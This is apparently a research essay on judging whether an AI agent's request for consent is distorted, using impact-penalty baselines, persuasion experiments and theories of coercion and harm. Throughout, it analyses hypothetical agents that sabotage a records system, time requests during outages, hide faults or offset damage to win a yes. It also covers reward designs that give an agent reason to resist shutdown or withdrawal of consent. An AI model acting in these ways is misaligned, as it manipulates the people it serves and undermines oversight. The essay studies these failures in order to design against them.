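The neutral agent in Sabour and colleagues' experiment was meant to be helpful, so it is closer to the safe policy that Lindner and colleagues want than to doing nothing. For purchases, 31.7% of decisions in the neutral group moved towards the good option, compared with 5.3% in the manipulative group. This gap combines the manipulative agent's harm with the neutral agent's help, and we can't say how much of it is harm without a third group that talked to no agent.

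The neutral group also moved to harmful options in 28.3% of its purchase decisions. Sabour and colleagues concede that their neutral agent may have had biases of its own, and some people probably change their ratings whenever they are asked twice. If the neutral agent pushed people towards harmful options, the 33-point gap understates what the manipulative agent did compared with no conversation at all. If it held them back from such options, the gap overstates it. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for purchases, which would make the gap about 27 points, but its detailed results and its table agree on the figures used here.)

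#### No AI, but still an argument

Akbulut and colleagues come closest to a world without the agent, but their cards also presented one choice more favourably than the other. In the health experiments, 46.3% of the people who started out on the opposite side changed sides after reading the cards. The experiments therefore measure how much more an AI persuades people than the cards do, and an AI that persuaded people exactly as much as the cards would have no measured effect.

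In health, the version of Gemini that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate did slightly worse than the cards, with 40.7% changing sides. It also strengthened the views of people already on its side significantly less often than the cards did. The researchers think the health cards, which they presented as reviews from focus groups, may have been unusually convincing. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and not very helpful. So the difference between investments and health in the table is partly a difference between two sets of cards, and it doesn't show that people are hard to manipulate about their health.

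One result from the public policy experiments favours measuring people's answers over inspecting the model's messages. The model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its responses when told to, and in 8.8% when not. A monitor that searched the conversation for tactics would have rated the first version as much worse, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their views, signed a petition or gave money. Another language model counted the tactics. It did well on clear examples but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on difficult ones.

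#### What a firm could test

In all three experiments, the AI influenced people's answers through their beliefs or through the text they approved. No experiment made refusal worse for the person, as cutting A does, or had the AI seek consent for an action it was rewarded for taking. The randomised evidence therefore supports the claim that an AI can change people's answers without their noticing, but it does not show how often people would agree after an agent had quietly damaged their alternative. An experimenter could test this with an imaginary records system at little risk to anyone.

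A firm with many customers could also withhold its agent from some of them at random. If it switches the agent off for a random half of its existing customers, it learns how people who depend on the agent respond to losing it, and they may agree to almost anything. If it instead withholds the agent from a random half of its new customers, it learns what they would answer had they never come to depend on it. For the owner who let the administrators go, the cut to 4 would have a distortion close to zero by the first method and 0.91 by the second.

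## Undoing changes before and after a request

A penalty for departing from a baseline also gives an agent a reason to return to it. This was harmful in the Vase experiment, where the agent rescued a vase and then put it back on the conveyor belt. It is useful on the errand to the store, where wind from the open front door would knock over a vase. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the door stays shut in the initial inaction baseline, so the agent has a reason to close it. The stepwise baseline doesn't provide that reason.

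Lindner and colleagues sort such cases by what the agent undoes. Offsetting is desirable when it reverses something that was only a means to the task, such as opening the door. It is undesirable when it reverses a consequence of completing the task, such as the vase being intact. They trace undesirable offsetting to the way designers write rewards. A designer usually rewards the event that signals completion, here taking the vase off the belt, and leaves out the consequences that made the task worth doing because there are too many to list. The agent therefore gets no reward for those consequences but is still penalized for them as departures from the baseline. Once it has collected its reward, it loses nothing by reversing them.

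We can tell the two kinds of offsetting apart here because we know what the errands are for. An agent doesn't know this, and according to Vika's post, that is why a baseline that discourages bad offsetting tends to discourage useful offsetting too. A request for consent helps because it gets a person to state which change they accept.

### Before and after the yes

Suppose the agent takes the stable system A offline for a legitimate test. When the test ends, only the agent can bring A back. While A is offline, keeping the records there is worth 0, and an owner who decided on that basis would agree to move them to B with probability 0.999.

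With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent incurs a penalty of $10\beta$ when it takes A offline and no further penalty for leaving it offline. If it waits a step and then asks, the distortion is 0. If the deviation measure is the absolute difference, the agent incurs another $10\beta$ for restoring A. Under the initial inaction baseline, A stays at 10 throughout, so the agent incurs a penalty of $10\beta$ for every further step A is offline, and a request during the outage has a distortion of 0.95. If the agent also incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distortion, it does better to restore A before asking whenever $\lambda$ exceeds $G$, its reward for moving the records. This threshold is the same however much of A is missing, because here the distortion equals the agent's gain in the probability of a yes.

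If the test is still running and the request can't wait, the agent can tell the owner when A will be back. The fallback position is then close to 10, provided A comes back whatever the owner answers.

After an honest yes, the same baseline gives the agent an incentive to act against the owner's interests. Suppose A has declined to 5 by itself, the owner has agreed to move, and the records are now on B, where they are worth 7. In the initial inaction baseline, they are still on A, worth 5. With the absolute difference, the agent incurs a penalty of $2\beta$ at every step that the records stay on B, which adds up to about $200\beta$ at a discount factor of 0.99. It has already collected its reward, so it gains by moving the records back. If the consent constraint also covers that move, the agent can lower B's value from 7 to 5 during maintenance, which also brings the penalty to 0.

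Penalizing only losses solves the problem in this case, but not when the owner has agreed to give something up. A few owners choose B even when A is worth 10, perhaps for reasons that these values leave out, and the agent then incurs a penalty of $3\beta$ per step for respecting their choice. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to undo the move in either case.

So a designer wants the initial inaction baseline up to the request and something that accepts the move afterwards. The switch happens when the owner says yes, but that approval doesn't cover everything the agent does from then on. To move the records, the agent may open a network connection between the two systems and make a temporary copy. The owner approved the move but, as with the open door, presumably wants the agent to close the connection and delete the copy when it has finished.

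### Giving back something else

Restoring the fallback position is more complicated when the agent can offset a loss with a gain elsewhere. Suppose it cuts A from 10 to 4 and gives the owner a free backup service worth 6, which the owner keeps on either system. Refusing is again worth 4 + 6 = 10, so a check on the total value of the fallback detects no change. But agreeing is now worth 7 + 6 = 13. The owner's answer depends on the value of agreeing minus the value of refusing, which has risen from −3 to 3. The probability of a yes therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.95, as it would have without the compensation.

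If agreeing meant giving up the compensation, the answer would not change. For instance, extra storage on A worth 6 would bring the value of refusing back to 10 and leave the value of agreeing at 7.

Even with the free backup, the owner has lost part of a system they were using, in an exchange they never accepted, and the agent picked the exchange for its effect on their answer. These objections remain even though one could argue that the backup does the owner no harm, since they end up with 12.9 on average instead of 9.9, and their choice has the same values as if the agent had left A alone and improved B to 13.

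A general deviation measure that Lindner and colleagues use, which covers both relative reachability and attainable utility, shows what a designer can do about this:

$$d_{VD}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Here $x$ runs over separate sources of value, $w_x$ is the weight of each, and $f$ turns a difference into a penalty. If A and the backup service are two sources of weight 1, the deviation is 6 when $f$ counts only losses and 12 when it takes the absolute difference. A designer who first adds up the value of the fallback and then compares the totals gets 0, because this in effect leaves out $f$.

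Scoring the sources separately also penalizes fair substitutions, such as replacing a worn-out disk with a slower but larger one that the owner would have preferred. The agent can deal with that by asking the owner before replacing the disk.

### Telling the owner the truth

Suppose A has a hidden fault that makes it worth 5, while the owner thinks it is worth 10. The agent finds and reports the fault, and the probability that the owner says yes rises from 0.05 to 0.88. If the agent had done nothing, the owner would never have heard of the fault, so the honest report has a distortion of 0.83. When $\lambda$ exceeds $G$, the agent does better by keeping quiet. The owner then nearly always refuses and ends up with 5.1 on average, compared with 6.8 if they had known. Offsetting makes this worse, because an agent that mentioned the fault last month now has a reason to reassure the owner before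 asking.

The definition of distortion requires an accurate description of the circumstances in the baseline, so the result depends on what that description includes. If it includes only what the owner would have learned without the agent, the agent still has a reason to keep quiet. If it also includes what the agent has found out, the owner in the baseline values A at 5 too, and the honest report has a distortion of 0. Silence then has a distortion of −0.83, because the real owner refuses what an informed owner would probably accept. Penalising distortion in both directions therefore gives the agent a reason to report the fault. Sabotage still registers as distortion, because an owner given an accurate description of an undamaged A would value it at 10.

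This also helps with selective honesty. Suppose B has a fault too, which makes it worth only 4. An owner who knew about both faults would agree with probability 0.27. An agent that reports only the fault in A gets a yes with probability 0.88 without lying, so the distortion is 0.61. To detect this distortion, the designer has to know what the agent found, which means reading its logs as well as its messages to the owner.

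### Paying for as long as the task stays done

To prevent unwanted offsetting, Vika prefers to keep the initial inaction baseline and reward the agent in every state where the task remains done, such as one with an intact vase. She argues that a reward function can't list everything the agent should leave alone, but the designer already has to specify what the agent should achieve.

In the records example, the agent would earn $g$ for every step that the records are on B, instead of a single payment of $G$. If the penalty counts only losses in the value of whichever system holds the records, then after an honest yes with A at 10, the agent incurs a penalty of $3\beta$ per step. It therefore leaves the records on B if $g$ is greater than $3\beta$.

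Lindner and colleagues have three objections to this repair. One is that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore side effects. For consent, these two thresholds are very close. Suppose the agent cuts A to 4 at step 1, waits, and asks at step 3. Its penalty is $6\beta$ at each of the three steps, or about $18\beta$ in all. If the owner agrees, the agent then earns $g - 3\beta$ per step indefinitely. If the owner refuses, it repairs A at once to end the penalty, but the owner doesn't know this when deciding. At a discount factor of 0.99, the higher chance of a yes is worth about $88(g - 3\beta)$, so the agent gains from cutting A once $g$ exceeds about $3.2\beta$. If $g$ is below $3\beta$, it has no reason to move the records at all. The designer would have to set $g$ between $3\beta$ and about $3.2\beta$ or add a separate penalty for distortion.

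They also point out that many tasks have no finished state. For example, an agent that answers someone's mail earns its reward bit by bit, and there is nothing to keep intact afterwards.

The remaining objection is that an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is complete has a reason to avoid being switched off. It has the same reason to prevent the owner from withdrawing consent. If the owner decides to move the records back to A, the reward ends, so the agent gains by making a return unattractive, for example by letting A decay once it is empty. A penalty that covers only the system holding the records would not apply to A at that point. An agent rewarded only once has no such reason, because it then has no further reward to lose.

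### Resetting the baseline at each approval

For tasks where a designer can't write such a reward, there is Vika's other suggestion, to restart the inaction baseline from the current state at each task reward. In the notation used earlier, the baseline is

$$s'_t = s_t^{(\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is the step of the latest reset. If there has been no reset, $\tau$ is 0 and this is the initial inaction baseline. If every step brings a reset, $\tau$ is $t-1$ and this is the stepwise baseline.

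The reset baseline gives the agent the right incentives in both household examples. The agent earns its reward when it takes the vase off the belt, so the next comparison starts with the vase safe and the agent has no reason to put it back. It earns nothing on the way to the store, so the door remains shut in the baseline for the whole trip. The designer still needs inaction rollouts at every reset, because otherwise a delayed effect already under way would become part of the new baseline without a penalty.

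The proposal also assumes that rewards are rare and exclude shaping terms, which are small rewards for progress that help an agent learn. If an agent got one for stepping outside, its baseline would include the open door before it reached the store. This is a serious weakness for judging consent. If the agent cuts A during a test and gets a small reward for finishing the test, the baseline restarts with A at 4, and the request that follows has a distortion of 0.

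An approval is a better trigger for resetting the baseline than a reward, because it comes from the person whose situation has changed. The reset has to wait until the agent has carried out what the owner approved. If it happened at the moment of approval, the new baseline would still have the records on A, and the agent would again have a reason to move them back.

However, resetting at every approval lets a distorted first approval become the reference for the second. Suppose the records are on B, worth 7, and the agent asks whether it may move them to system C, where they would be worth 8. The owner agrees with probability 0.73. The table compares two ways the records could have reached B.

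| How the owner came to agree to B | Distortion of the first approval | Second request, no reset | Second request, reset at every approval | Second request, reset only at undistorted approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A declined to 5 by itself | 0 | −0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent cut A from 10 to 4 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |

The honest history shows why a designer would want resets. Without them, the records in the baseline are on A, which is worth 5, and the owner would agree to C with probability 0.95. The comparison gives a distortion of −0.22, although the agent did only what the owner approved. In the other history, A would still be worth 10 without the agent, and the owner would agree to C with probability 0.12. Resetting at every approval hides this, because C's 8 is then compared with B's 7 and looks like an improvement.

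The condition that blocks this is that a reset counts only if the approval that triggers it was itself undistorted when measured from the previous valid reset. If the owner approves request $q$ at step $a$, and the previous valid reset was at $\tau$, the new reset is valid only if

$$P(\text{yes}\mid s_a, q) - P(\text{yes}\mid s_a^{(\tau)}, q) \le \varepsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\varepsilon$. The start counts as the first valid reset. The approval that followed the cut fails with 0.91, so the designer measures the request about C from the start and gets 0.61. Negative values pass, since an owner who agrees although the agent has made agreement less likely has not been pushed into it.

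The condition keeps the damage out of the baseline if the damage caused the owner to say yes, but not if the owner would have said yes anyway. Suppose the agent cuts A to 4 and then asks to run a routine disk check, which the owner would approve with probability 0.98 regardless of A's state. The distortion is 0, so the reset is valid and the new baseline has A at 4. If the agent then asks about moving to B, the distortion is again 0.

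A designer can close this gap by adding the approved action to the old baseline instead of starting a new one. The baseline then describes a world in which the agent has done only what it had valid approval for. After the disk check, A is worth 10 in that world and has a checked disk, and the request to move again has a distortion of 0.91. The open connection and the temporary copy also still count as departures from the baseline, because nobody approved them as lasting changes. However, someone has to predict this world all the way from the start, which resetting the baseline would avoid.

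An invalid approval can also leave an old baseline in force for years. Penalising the agent for departing from that baseline would push it to move the records back to A long after the firm had reorganised its work around B. *Low-impact agency* warned about this kind of late reversal. It seems better to use the old baseline only for judging new requests. The agent can repair A, explain what happened and ask whether the records should stay on B. An undistorted yes would justify resetting the baseline.

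### Four baselines for offsetting a risk

The reset condition works only if the designer measures the first approval correctly, and the initial inaction baseline sometimes gives a distortion near 0 for deliberate damage. Moral philosophers have a similar difficulty with people who impose a risk on others and then make up for it. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2021) ask whether someone who does something too risky and then reduces the risk by the same amount has acted permissibly overall. They think it depends on how the person reduces the risk, and that the actions together must impose no excessive risk compared with any of four baselines. Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, sets out the four baselines using Barry and Cullity's example of a boater whose trip releases 100 units of a toxin into a river, which adds one expected death from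 cancer in the town downstream.

| Baseline | What happens in it | The case that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The boater neither goes boating nor reduces any risk | The boater runs an extractor that removes 100 units |
| Moralized | The boater does only the risk reduction already owed | The town had paid the boater to remove those 100 units |
| Attributional | Neither the boater nor the person the boater stopped adds any risk | The boater pays a neighbour, Ned, to cancel an equally toxic trip |
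| Combined | All of these adjustments apply together | Cases that mix the features above |

The boater with the extractor passes. The other two fail, although the river is no more toxic than if they had done nothing.

The Standard Baseline is close to initial inaction, and the next two baselines cover cases that initial inaction misses. Suppose A's value would fall from 10 to 5 without maintenance, and the owner has hired the agent to prevent this. The agent does the maintenance, then lowers A's value to 5 before making the request. The distortion is 0 when measured from initial inaction. In the Moralized Baseline, the agent does the work it owes and nothing else, so A is worth 10 and the distortion is 0.83. This baseline also gives a sensible result for the owner who let the administrators go, because an agent can't use maintenance it owed to offset damage it did.

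The Attributional Baseline handles the case of two agents that would each cut A to 4 if the other didn't. It leaves out the cut the other agent would have made, so A stays at 10 in the baseline and the agent that made the cut gets a distortion of 0.91. The designer still has to separate damage by others from natural decline, because natural decline stays in the baseline.

In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, a later reply to a critic, Barry and Cullity discuss a boater who pollutes one river and runs the extractor in another. This worsens one town's prospects and improves another's, and they doubt that the benefit to one town can justify the risk to the other. An agent that works for many owners should therefore not get credit for keeping their average fallback steady. Barry and Cullity also consider the delay between emitting greenhouse gases and offsetting them. If the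 offsets lag by a year and the gases last about a thousand years, the expected loss of life from a lifetime's emissions shrinks from six months to about four hours. But an agent can choose when to ask. If A is offline for one hour a year and the agent asks during that hour, the average outage is negligible but the distortion is still 0.95.

Berkey accepts the first two baselines but objects to the Attributional one. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units, and the boater and Ned each plan a trip that will release 100 more. The boater can spend $100 to extract 100 units. Ned still goes, and the river ends up with 1,100. Or the boater can pay Ned $50 to stay home and spend the other $50 to extract 50 units, which leaves 1,050. The second plan is better for the town and costs the boater the same, but only the first meets the Attributional Baseline. Once the boater pays Ned to stay home,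 that baseline no longer includes Ned's trip, so the 1,050 units are compared with 1,000.

The same thing can happen to the owner of the records. Suppose a test by the agent has lowered A by 2, and a rival agent is about to lower it by another 2. The agent has time either to repair all of its own damage, which leaves A at 8 after the rival acts, or to stop the rival and repair half of it, which leaves A at 9. Measured from the Attributional Baseline, the distortion is 0 in the first case and 0.07 in the second, even though the second leaves the owner with a better fallback.

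Berkey would require the boater to spend at least the cost of extracting all of their own toxin, in whatever way lowers the total risk most. His reason is that other people's bad intentions shouldn't make it cheaper to impose a risk. A minimum based on cost gives less guidance for software, which can often repair its own damage with a single command. His example still shows that the Attributional Baseline makes a poor prohibition. It can be less strict as a test for consent, since a distortion of 0.07 is only a reason for a closer look, which would show that the agent had stopped a rival.

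Even a complete offset doesn't always remove the wrong. Byrne, in *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die Without Increasing the Risk That You Will Kill Them*, returns to the boater who filters out as much toxin as the boat released. Byrne holds that if Ben drinks some of the boat's toxin, the boater has still poisoned and so wronged him. He contrasts this with a woman who swaps a gunman's eight-chamber revolver for a six-chamber one and takes one of his four bullets. The victim's chance of dying is one half both before and after she interferes, and Byrne thinks she hasn't wronged the victim.

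An agent that affects an owner's answer is more like the woman, because somebody else takes the decisive step. If the agent restores A before asking, it has removed the influence, and the request is no longer objectionable. But if the outage destroyed a day's records, the agent caused that loss itself, and restoring A to 10 doesn't make up for it, just as the filter doesn't make up for what happened to Ben.

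## Baselines in theories of coercion and harm

"Your money or your life" is a threat when a robber says it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that a pharmaceutical company could make the same proposal and be offering to save someone. Both tell the person what will happen if they pay and if they don't, so the wording alone doesn't determine whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. Most philosophers distinguish the two by comparing the result of refusing with a baseline. Refusing a threat leaves the person worse off than the baseline, while refusing an offer doesn't.

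The sabotage of system A is easy to condemn, so these theories should also be tested on a harder case. Suppose no agent tampers with A, but a rival company develops B, and most of A's customers prefer it and switch. A's maker can no longer afford to support A properly, and its value to our owner, who was content with it, falls from 10 to 4. The rival then offers the owner B, worth 7, and the owner agrees with probability 0.95. The distortion is 0.91 against the starting state, 0.91 against a world in which the rival did nothing, and 0 against stepwise inaction if the rival waits a step before asking. The figures are the same as in the sabotage case, yet many people would call this owner's consent valid.

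### The normal course of events

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) framed the modern debate on coercion. On his account, somewhat simplified, P coerces Q if P credibly tells Q that an action will have a consequence that makes it less attractive, and Q refrains partly for that reason. P's proposal is a threat if the consequence is worse for Q than the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

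An agent that silently cuts A and then asks a polite question doesn't meet these conditions, because it never announces a consequence. Nozick's account covers proposals, and the agent did the damage before making one. We can still use his baseline to ask whether the 4 that the owner keeps after refusing is worse than what the owner would have had in the normal course of events.

"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and the two differ in Nozick's best-known case. A slave-owner beats his slave every day, regardless of the slave's behaviour. One day he proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs a disagreeable task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick resolves the conflict by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the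 proposal a threat.

The same rule can make the usual course of events the baseline. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, recalls Nozick's example of a drug dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 and now also demands that the addict perform an unpleasant task. We may suppose that morality requires the dealer not to sell the drug at all. The addict prefers the usual sale to no sale, so the usual sale is the baseline and the new demand is a threat.

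For the records, let $f_e$ be the value of A in the expected course of events and $f_m$ its value in the morally required one. The owner prefers the higher value, so Nozick's baseline is

$$f_N = \max(f_e, f_m)$$

Suppose the agent cut A a year ago and the owner has come to expect a value of 4, so $f_e$ is 4. The agent should have left A alone, so $f_m$ is 10 and the distortion is 0.91. In the rival's case, the owner also expects 4 by the time the offer arrives, but the rival never had a duty to keep A's customers loyal, so $f_e$ and $f_m$ are both 4 and the distortion is 0. Nozick's test therefore gives the answers most people want, but only the moral baseline, $f_m$, distinguishes the two cases.

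The expected course of events behaves like a slow version of the stepwise baseline, since damage becomes normal once the owner gets used to it. The expected course also depends on when we ask what the owner expected. Before the rival appeared, the owner expected A to stay at 10, and if we use that expectation as $f_e$, the rival's offer counts as a threat. Nozick avoided this problem in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974) by dropping expectations. On his account, a worker who must take a bad job or starve still chooses voluntarily if everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights. By that standard, the owner accepts the rival's offer voluntarily, whatever they once expected.

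If a person's preferences can decide which of two baselines applies, one might ask why they shouldn't decide the baseline in every case. Michael Gorr argued that they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people would like to be paid without working and to receive electricity without paying, so ordinary commerce would look like coercion against such a baseline. Similarly, an owner who would like A to be worth 20 would almost certainly refuse B if it were, so an honest request made after A had declined to 5 would have a distortion of 0.88 against that baseline.

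Harry Frankfurt objected to the idea of the normal course itself. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than usual, but he has only made a poorer offer. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, calls Frankfurt's replacement the subtraction baseline. Zimmerman makes a similar comparison with what the person could do for themselves if the proposer had made no proposal. This is close to the inaction baselines, and the result again depends on how much we subtract. If we subtract only the agent's request, A is still at 4 and the distortion is 0, as with stepwise inaction after a pause. If we subtract everything the agent has done, we get the initial-inaction baseline and a distortion of 0.91.

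### What the owner has a right to

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) defines the moral baseline more precisely. On his account, a proposal is a threat if the proposer indicates that he will leave a person who refuses worse off than they ought to be. Wertheimer often judges this by whether the proposer would violate the person's rights. The threat coerces only if the person also has no reasonable choice but to give in.

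Suppose the agent's operator has signed a contract that guarantees the owner an A worth at least 8. The table compares initial inaction with this entitlement. In the last row the request comes from the rival, which has promised the owner nothing.

| What happened before the request | Fallback at the request | Distortion against initial inaction | Distortion against what the requester owes |
|---|---|---|---|
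| The agent cut A from 10 to 4 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| The agent lowered A from 10 to 8 | 8 | 0.22 | 0 |
| A declined to 5 and the agent let it | 5 | 0 | 0.61 |
| The rival outcompeted A | 4 | 0.91 | 0 |

The two measures give different results in every row and opposite results in the last two. The agent that neglects A has broken its contract, although it has had no influence compared with inaction. The rival has had a great deal of influence by that standard without breaking any contract.

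None of the three formal baselines corresponds to this one, because 8 is not A's starting value, its value a step ago, or the value it would have had without the agent. The 8 comes from a document, so it may appear nowhere in A's history, and no model of how A behaves could produce it. (Barry and Cullity's Moralized Baseline comes nearest, since it uses a world in which the agent does what it owed and nothing else.) Rights are also held against particular people, and a baseline that consists of a single state can't represent who owes what. If A's own maker had promised the owner 8 until the end of next year, the owner would be worse off than they ought to be, but the maker, not the rival, would have wronged them.

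Wertheimer's second condition makes the sabotage look less like coercion. If the owner refuses, the firm keeps a slow records system it could live with, so the owner has a reasonable choice even though they say yes 95% of the time. Zimmerman sets a similar requirement numerically: a proposal coerces only if complying is better than refusing by at least some threshold $n$, though he admits that nobody can say exactly what $n$ is. In the records example the gap is $7 - 4 = 3$. This gap also determines the owner's probability of saying yes, so, like distortion, it can be the same for a damaged alternative as for a better offer.

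According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer allowed different baselines for different purposes, but thought we need a moral one to say when coercion is wrong or reduces the victim's responsibility. The notes also show that adopting a moral baseline leaves much unsettled. Throwing someone overboard violates their rights, but it is less clear that refusing an easy rescue does. If it doesn't, a passer-by could demand a drowning person's savings in return for rescue without threatening them. The same difficulty arises when an agent notices that A is about to fail and could prevent this with one command that nobody has hired it to give.

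### What the proposer prevented

Zimmerman wants an account of coercion that doesn't rely on rights. He concedes that the slave-owner makes an offer, because the slave would rather do the task than take the beating. But he calls the offer coercive, because the slave would strongly prefer to start from a different situation, freedom. An offer is coercive in this sense only if the preferred situation is feasible and the proposer is actively preventing the person from having it.

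His main example has two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a man, leaves him on the beach and plans to offer him a terrible job the next day. The other finds the man first and offers him an equally terrible job. Either job is better for the man than starving, and both owners may be exploiting him. But only the kidnapper's offer is coercive, because only the kidnapper keeps him from the better jobs on the mainland.

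By this test, the agent that cuts a stable A makes a coercive offer, because it took away a feasible A worth 10 that the owner preferred to B. An honest agent that asks after A has lost value resembles the factory owner who finds the man on the beach. If the agent cuts A to 4 when it would have fallen to 5 anyway, the only alternative it has prevented is an A worth 5, which was worse than B, so the offer isn't coercive. The initial-inaction baseline gives nearly the same result, with a distortion of 0.07.

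The two also agree about an agent that didn't cause the original damage. Zimmerman thinks that a slave-owner who stops a slave from getting free coerces the slave, even if someone else did the enslaving. Suppose A was already down to 4 when the firm switched the agent on, and the agent blocks the engineers from repairing it. The starting-state baseline gives 0, but initial inaction gives 0.91 because the engineers would have repaired A if the agent had done nothing.

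Zimmerman's test gives a different result from the initial-inaction baseline when the owner depends on the agent. The initial-inaction baseline includes two years of neglect, so cutting A to 4 had a distortion of −0.04. Zimmerman asks only what the owner would have had without the obstacle, and without the cut they would have had an A worth 10. His test also doesn't count partial influence. If the agent cuts A from 6.5 to 4, the probability of a yes rises by 0.33, but B was already the better option before the cut, so on his account the offer isn't coercive.

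In a perfectly competitive labour market, taking away one employer's offer changes nothing, because the next employer pays the same. Zimmerman points out that a wage offer there can be coercive only if we subtract the whole type of action rather than one instance of it. We face the same choice with the two agents that would each have cut A if the other hadn't, since we can subtract either one agent's cut or both. Nozick worried that nobody knows what the world would be like without some type of action, such as punishment, but we can make a fair guess when the case involves only two agents in one firm.

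The formal baselines do not consider intention, but Zimmerman thinks it sometimes matters. One prosecutor has a strong case, charges a man with trafficking, and later thinks of offering him a lesser charge in return for evidence. Another has a weak case and brings the same trafficking charge to frighten the man into that bargain. Zimmerman considers only the second prosecutor's offer coercive. An agent that asks for consent while A is offline for a genuine test has the same distortion, 0.95, as one that schedules the test to get a yes.

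Zimmerman's account runs into trouble with the lawful rival. The owner would have kept an A worth 10 if the rival had stayed out of the market. It doesn't help to say that keeping A alive would have cost the rival too much, because Zimmerman ignores the proposer's costs when the proposer played an active part in removing the alternative. He is also inclined to say that someone who quietly corners the market in penicillin and then sells it at an outrageous price coerces the patients who buy it. We could reply that the rival bought up nothing and that A's other customers left of their own accord. We could also reply that the rival built B to sell it, not to make this owner vulnerable, but Zimmerman wasn't sure whether intention is always required.

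An editor of the journal put a similar case to Zimmerman. In one version, P steals a car that Q needs for work and offers to return it if Q does a disagreeable task. In the other, Q had stolen the car from P years before, and P takes it back and makes the same offer. The only important difference is that P now acts within his rights. Zimmerman replied that his intuitions about the second version were not definite, and that we may have to give up some intuitions if the theory is otherwise sound. I think this reply gives the objection too little weight when the question is consent. If we judge the saboteur and the rival alike, we will have to either treat ordinary competition as suspect or accept sabotage.

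A causal baseline is better understood as measuring only whether the rival influenced the owner's answer. The rival did change it, so 0.91 is the correct figure. Whether that influence was wrongful depends on what the rival was free to do, which a more accurate forecast of A wouldn't settle.

### Is a moral baseline circular?

Zimmerman objects that if we need to know people's rights before we can say whether someone coerced them, the charge of coercion seems to add nothing. With a moral baseline, we couldn't say whether capitalists coerce wage workers until we had decided whether capitalist property is just, and by then the label would no longer matter. He also argues that a moral baseline gives the wrong explanation of why coercion is bad. In his view, coercion is bad because it undermines freedom, but a moral baseline traces the wrong to an earlier obligation that somebody broke.

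The circularity seems worse when the question is about consent. We ask whether the owner consented in order to find out what the agent has a right to do, but the baseline already assumes who had which rights.

The reply is that these are different rights. The owner's entitlement to a working A comes from a contract that was in force before anyone mentioned B, so we can establish it without first deciding whether the owner validly agreed to move the records. The argument would be circular only if the right to a working A depended on whether that agreement was valid. Wertheimer built his theory from American law on contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to searches and medical procedures, where courts can often establish the earlier rights before judging the agreement.

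This works well for the records and less well where people dispute the earlier rights. Slave-owners often acted legally, so under a baseline of legal rights, Nozick's threat would count as an offer again. Calling the competition lawful doesn't settle the rival's case either. If the law let the rival sell B at a loss until A's maker went bankrupt, some people would no longer regard the owner's consent as valid.

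Leaving rights out doesn't avoid such judgements either. Zimmerman describes workers in Youngstown, Ohio, who faced layoffs and tried to buy their steel plant but couldn't raise the capital. He leaves open whether the owners of that capital had prevented an alternative or merely failed to help, although on his account the answer determines whether the resulting wage offers could be coercive. Someone who uses a moral baseline at least has to state the judgement openly.

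### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, met the same choice when they turned a philosophical account of harm into mathematics. On that account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. In the formula, the agent takes action $a$ in circumstances $x$ with outcome $y$, $U$ is the person's utility, and $\bar{a}$ is a default action:

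$$h(a,x,y) = \int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

$y^*$ ranges over the outcomes the default action might have had for this person, given what actually happened. The harm is the average loss compared with those outcomes, and the maximum ensures that gains don't cancel losses.

The paper's opening example shows why harm has to be calculated for individuals. Half of the patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so comparing survival rates doesn't distinguish them. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is 0. An agent that maximises $U - \lambda h$ therefore chooses the first treatment for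 any positive $\lambda$.

Average consent rates can hide harm in the same way. Suppose an agent serves two owners who each value A at 7 and agree to B half the time. The agent lowers A's value to 4 for the first owner and raises it to 10 for the second. Their probabilities of agreeing to B become 0.95 and 0.05. The average is still 0.50, so an experiment that compares averages would detect no distortion. If the default is to leave A alone, the formula gives a harm of 3 to the first owner.

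The judgment of harm still depends on the default action $\bar{a}$. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default for judging the harm done by a medicine, and standard clinical policy for judging negligence. They also discuss Alice, who doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. If she owes him nothing, the default is not to give them, and she does no harm. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand them over, and she harms him by keeping them. They don't offer a general method for choosing the default or claim that it is always the morally best action, but in Alice's case it is determined by what she owes Bob.

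With the value of A at the request as the owner's utility, the records example works out as follows.

| What happened | Default action | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cut a stable A to 4 | Leave A alone | 6 |
| A declined to 5 and the agent let it | Leave A alone | 0 |
| A declined to 5 and the agent let it | Keep A at 8, as agreed | 3 |
| The rival outcompeted A | Stay out of the market | 6 |
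| The rival outcompeted A | Compete as it did | 0 |

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) offers a competing definition of harm that uses a default utility instead of a default action. An outcome can count as harm only if its utility falls below that default, much as Wertheimer asks whether someone is worse off than they ought to be. Choosing a default utility is no easier than choosing a default action. The paper accepts that different defaults lead to different verdicts, and that reasonable people can disagree about which default is right in a case such as euthanasia.

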